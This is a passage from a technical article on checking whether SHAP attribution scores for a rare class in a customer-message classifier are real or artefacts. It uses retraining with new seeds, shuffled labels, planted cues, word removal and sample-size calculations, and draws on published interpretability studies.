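Retraining with different random seeds shows whether a score depends on randomness in training. Over 20 seeds, "refund" has an average score of 0.39 (standard deviation 0.05) and the longest bar every time. For rude staff, no bar exceeds 0.07 with any seed. One unlucky training run therefore can't explain either result.

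*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes a formal version of this test, which needs at least five models. For two features, the analyst takes the gap between their scores in each model and calculates:

Z = average gap / (standard deviation of the gap / √number of models)

The paper calls the order of the two features unstable if Z is below 1.96. On nine of the ten datasets with unstable pairs, the absolute correlation between Z and instability was above 0.8.

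However, Z grows with the number of models even when the models disagree just as much. If the average gap is half its standard deviation, about 31% of single models reverse the order. Z is then 1.1 with five models but 2.5 with 25, which is high enough for the pair to pass. A high Z means the analyst knows the average order, which is useful for an average over many models. For someone deploying one model, the share of reversals is more useful.

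The same paper tested word features on newsgroup posts, using 50 XGBoost models. The top-scoring word was unstable in 60% of the posts, but only two pairs of words often changed order in the overall ranking. A mean over six messages is much closer to a score from a single post than to an average over a whole dataset.

Changing the seed doesn't change the 24 training messages about dangerous products. *RoSHAP* (2026) repeatedly resamples the training data, refits the model and recalculates the SHAP values. If the analyst does this for the message classifier and keeps the class counts fixed, the score for "refund" ranges from 0.03 to 0.77 in the middle 95% of runs, and "refund" has the longest bar in only 58% of runs. The score is stable for these 24 messages, but another 24 might have given a different word the highest score.

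*RoSHAP* also saves computing time by approximating the distribution of a feature's overall score with a normal curve, which is valid under mild conditions. Rare words in small classes may not meet those conditions. A word that occurs in only one of the 24 messages is missing from 36% of the resamples, so its score is roughly zero in those and larger in the rest.

### Shuffled labels

The analyst shuffles the labels among all 5,000 messages and repeats the whole analysis to see what results the class counts alone can produce. Each class keeps its number of training and test messages, but the labels are no longer related to the words. The table compares the real results with those from 1,000 shuffled runs, in log-odds.

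| | Dangerous products | Rude staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training messages | 24 | 176 |
| Test messages | 6 | 44 |
| Longest bar, real labels | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Median longest bar, shuffled labels | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Length exceeded in 5% of shuffled runs | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Shuffled runs with a bar at least as long as the real one | 13% | 19% |

When the labels are meaningless, the longest bar for the class with six test messages is typically 0.28, seven times as long as the longest bar for rude staff. This is because the model learns larger accidental effects when a class has few training messages, and the average of those effects is noisier when the class has few test messages.

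At least one bar is as long as the one for "refund" in 13% of the shuffled runs, so the test does not rule out the class counts as the cause of that word's long bar. If the analyst had picked "refund" before seeing the chart, the evidence would look much stronger, because the bar for "refund" reaches 0.40 in only about 0.3% of the runs. But the analyst noticed the word because it had the longest of 50 bars, so the fair comparison is with the longest bar in each run.

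The rude-staff scores are no larger than one would expect if the labels were meaningless. Either the 50 words carry little information about rude staff, or the class has too few examples for the analysis to detect that information.

This kind of test goes back to *Permutation importance* (2010), in which Altmann and colleagues wanted to correct a bias in random forests towards categorical features with many categories. They shuffled the outcome repeatedly, recorded each feature's importance, and used the results to calculate a p-value for the importance measured with the original outcome. In their simulated data, the method recovered the informative features and did not give significant p-values to uninformative ones.

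With few shuffles, the p-values are coarse. Five shuffles, for example, cannot give a p-value below 1/6. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* explains that Altmann and colleagues reduced the number of shuffles needed by fitting a standard distribution, such as the normal, to the shuffled scores.

That shortcut is risky for small classes. A word gets a long bar by chance only if it is unusual in both the class's training messages and its test messages, for example unusually common in both. The score is roughly a product of two chance deviations, so most values are tiny and a few are very large. If both deviations are normal, their product lies more than 4.8 standard deviations from zero about 0.3% of the time. A fitted normal curve would put that chance at about 0.0002%, so "refund" would look overwhelmingly significant.

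*Conditional variable importance for random forests* points out that shuffling the labels tests the hypothesis that no feature is related to the outcome. A word can therefore score higher than it does under shuffled labels merely because it tends to occur with another word that matters. Shuffling one word's column keeps the other words informative, but it breaks the correlations between that word and the others, which shuffling the labels preserves.

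Retraining can also take too much computation. *The revival of the Gini importance?* calls such tests infeasible for genetic data with very many features, and describes a method for random forests that needs less computation. The method treats negative importance scores as noise and mirrors them to estimate how large the positive scores of useless features can be. This would not work for signed SHAP means, because a negative score may mean that a word really lowers the model's output for the class.

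### A recent test with shuffled columns

*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (González, 2026) shows how badly scores can mislead when categories have very few examples. The dataset contains 199 protein fragments from tumours, 129 of which provoke an immune response. One feature records the gene each fragment comes from, and because there are 173 different genes, most have only one example.

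González trained twelve types of model. In the five that learn a separate weight for every category, the gene received between 69% and 82% of the total mean absolute SHAP value. González then shuffled the categorical columns, retrained the models and recalculated the scores. In four of the five, the shuffled gene column received almost exactly the same share as the real one. In the fifth, the real column received 1.45 times as much as the shuffled one, but González drew no conclusion from this because the results varied implausibly little between that model's shuffled runs.

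The attribution scores also came from examples the models had trained on, which probably made the effect larger. The models would not have seen most of the genes in new fragments, and so would have no learned weights for them.

The shuffled control can also miss a feature that matters. Another feature, the HLA allele, records which variant of an immune-system molecule presents the fragment. In the six tree-based models, its real share was 2.3 to 4.3 times its shuffled share. In linear discriminant analysis, which had the best balanced accuracy, none of the seven features, including the allele, had a larger share than its shuffled version. Yet when the allele was removed after the gene, that model's balanced accuracy fell from 0.713 to 0.649. This is partly because the scores are shares of a total, so a useless feature that takes 80% leaves only 20% for the others, which makes a useful feature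 harder to detect.

### Randomisation checks on the attribution method

Shuffled labels can also test the attribution method itself, rather than a particular score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on shuffled labels until the models had memorised more than 95% of the training examples, then compared their heat maps with those from models trained on the real labels. They also replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. If a method's maps hardly change in these checks, its maps cannot reflect what the network learned.

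Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, failed, and its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps still looked like the original object after several layers were randomised. Their absolute values stayed correlated with those of the original maps, but the correlation between the signed values fell to about zero almost at once.

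Bar charts of absolute scores have a similar weakness. A word that occurs in 1% of messages usually has a small mean absolute score in any model, while a common word can more easily get a large one. Two very different models can therefore rank words similarly. An analyst who compares real and shuffled models should also compare the signed scores.

Later work has made these checks look less conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the random-weights check's results depend on the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passed on purpose-built tasks. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues showing that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because some of the input's structure survives the randomisation. Sarpong and Commey consider the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative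 for the task.

The random-weights check would add little for the message classifier. SHAP works from the model's outputs, so its scores have to change when the outputs do. In *Playing the network backward*, a version of SHAP gave completely flat maps once the randomised network's output no longer depended on the image regions.

### Planting a known cue

A score near zero is informative only if the analysis would have found a real cue. To check this, the analyst adds an invented word to some of the rude-staff messages, in both the training and the test data, and to 1% of the other messages. After retraining, the analyst counts the cue as detected if its bar is longer than the longest bar in 95% of the shuffled runs, which means above 0.06 for rude staff and above 0.47 for dangerous products. The table shows how often the cue is detected when the analyst repeats the experiment with different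 random choices of messages.

| Share of the class's messages with the cue | Detected, rude staff | Detected, dangerous products |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 100% | 98% |
| 20% | 100% | 55% |
| 10% | 95% | 15% |
| 5% | 40% | 3% |

For rude staff, the analysis would almost certainly have found any word that occurred in 10% or more of the class's messages and hardly anywhere else, so the flat row means that none of the 50 words is such a cue. There could still be rarer cues, or common words that are only slightly more frequent in complaints about staff.

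For the dangerous products class, the analyst can plant a cue that resembles "refund", which occurs in six of the class's 24 training messages and in 10% of messages overall. The planted cue therefore goes into 25% of the class's messages and 10% of the others. Its expected score is only 0.17, and the analysis detects it about 10% of the time. The failure of "refund" to beat the shuffled labels is hardly evidence against it, because a real cue of this strength would usually fail too. If "refund" is a real cue of this strength, its score of 0.40 is more than twice the expected value.

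*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used a similar idea with images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Since the experimenters knew which object mattered, they could check whether the heat maps highlighted it. The maps highlighted it accurately and clearly differed from those of a random network.

The main weakness is that a planted cue is easier to detect than most real ones, because an invented word has no synonyms, misspellings or companion words that share its attribution. The detection rates in the table are therefore probably too high for ordinary words. A harder version would plant one of several interchangeable words in each message.

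### Removing the word

The analyst checks the scores against the model's behaviour by deleting "refund" from the three dangerous-product messages that contain it and running the model again. The class's log-odds fall by about 1.0 in each message. Deleting the five words with the longest bars from the rude-staff messages changes that class's log-odds by only 0.15 on average, compared with about 3 in the same test on billing.

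The model therefore does respond to "refund", so the effect is not an artefact of the attribution method. The model also makes little use of the leading words for rude staff. But deleting a word cannot show whether the model learned a real pattern, because a model that had memorised a coincidence in 24 messages would react in the same way.

The removal test also adds little to the SHAP value when a word's effect does not depend on the other words. "Refund" scores +0.9 when present and −0.1 when absent, so removing it should produce a change of 1.0. Removal is more informative when words interact, or when the analyst suspects an error in an approximate version of SHAP.

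Sarpong and Commey describe a related test for images, the insertion curve. It starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the features in order of their scores, highest first. If the scores are faithful to the model, the prediction should rise quickly. For a message, the analyst would start with no words and add them one at a time.

An analyst can test whether a model needs a word by removing it from the data and retraining. González did this with the tumour fragments. The gene had the highest SHAP share in five of the twelve types of model, but removing it barely changed the average balanced accuracy across all twelve, which went from 0.719 to 0.714. Removing both the gene and the allele lowered it to 0.629.

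González explains that SHAP measures how far a trained model's output moves when a feature changes, while retraining without the feature tests whether performance drops. The two can disagree even in large datasets. *Null importance* (2026) shows that a feature can add nothing when all the others are available and still have a non-zero Shapley value, because it helps when only some of the others are known. If "refund" nearly always appeared with "money", SHAP would assign importance to both words, but retraining without one of them might not reduce performance.

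Retraining also requires measuring performance, which is a problem for the smallest class. If the model recognises three of the six messages when trained with the word "refund" and two when retrained without it, the difference is one message.

### Unnatural inputs

Deleting a word can create a message that no customer would write. If "refund" and "money" always occur together in the training data, the model's output for a message containing only one of them may be arbitrary. The change in log-odds then partly reflects how the model handles unusual inputs. Many versions of SHAP have the same problem because they combine values from different examples. Agreement between SHAP and a removal test therefore does not rule it out.

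Rare classes are more exposed to this, as the frost study suggested for random noise. Vascotto and colleagues limited the problem by tuning their changes until at least 95% of the altered validation examples kept their predicted class. A removal test cannot use that rule because it checks whether the prediction changes.

A better option is to replace "refund", and the words that usually accompany it, with text from the most similar real message that lacks it. This donor message should come from the same class, since a billing message would bring in billing words and lower the log-odds for other reasons. Only 18 training messages about dangerous products lack "refund", so a close match may not exist. To check the replacements, the analyst can measure how far each altered message is from its nearest training message and compare this with the same distance for unaltered messages. If the altered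 messages are much further away, the removal test is unreliable.

### How many messages would settle the question

The remaining doubt about "refund" is whether it really marks complaints about dangerous products. The six test messages give a mean score of 0.40 with a 95% t interval of ±0.57, which includes zero. For a margin of error h, the number of messages needed is approximately:

n = (1.96σ/h)²

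On the probability scale, estimating a mean to within 0.02 with σ = 0.1 takes (1.96 × 0.1/0.02)², or about 97 messages. The number is the same for "refund" in log-odds, where σ is about 0.5 and a margin of 0.1 would be precise enough. The analyst should again collect these messages directly from that class instead of enlarging a random test set.

The model's effect of 1.0 would still come from 24 training messages, but the new messages would allow a simpler check without the model, which is to count how many contain "refund". If the word is no more common in complaints about dangerous products than elsewhere, about 10 of the 97 should contain it. If it occurs in a quarter of these complaints, about 24 should, which would hardly ever happen by chance if the word were no more common there.

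### From test results to likely causes

The results for rude staff and "refund" match two of the patterns in the table. The flat row for rude staff mostly reflects real model behaviour, since the model has learned no strong cue among the 50 words. The model does use "refund" too, but six test messages and 24 training messages are too few to show whether the word is a reliable cue or a coincidence.

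| Pattern of results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Exact zeros for every word, and no explained examples in the class | Artefact of an empty group |
| Near zero in probabilities but not in log-odds | Artefact of the output scale |
| Near zero over all examples but not over the class's own | Artefact of averaging over other classes |
| Mean near zero but mean absolute value large | Positive and negative scores cancel |
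| Sign or size changes with the background | The scores answer different comparisons, so the analyst must choose one |
| Large score, but matched samples from a large class often miss by as much | Possibly chance in the choice of explained examples |
| Ranking changes from seed to seed | Several models fit about equally well, often because features overlap |
| Large score that shuffled labels rarely match, and removal changes the output | The model relies on the feature, and the link is probably not a coincidence |
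| Large SHAP score, but retraining without the feature costs nothing | Other features carry the same information, or the model memorised rare categories |
| Near zero throughout, a planted cue is detected, and removal changes little (rude staff) | The model has no strong cue for the class among these features |
| Near zero throughout, and a planted cue is not detected either | Cannot be decided with these data |
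| Removal changes the output, but shuffled labels often produce a score as large and a planted cue of similar strength usually goes undetected ("refund") | The model uses the feature, but whether it is a real cue for the class cannot be decided with these data |
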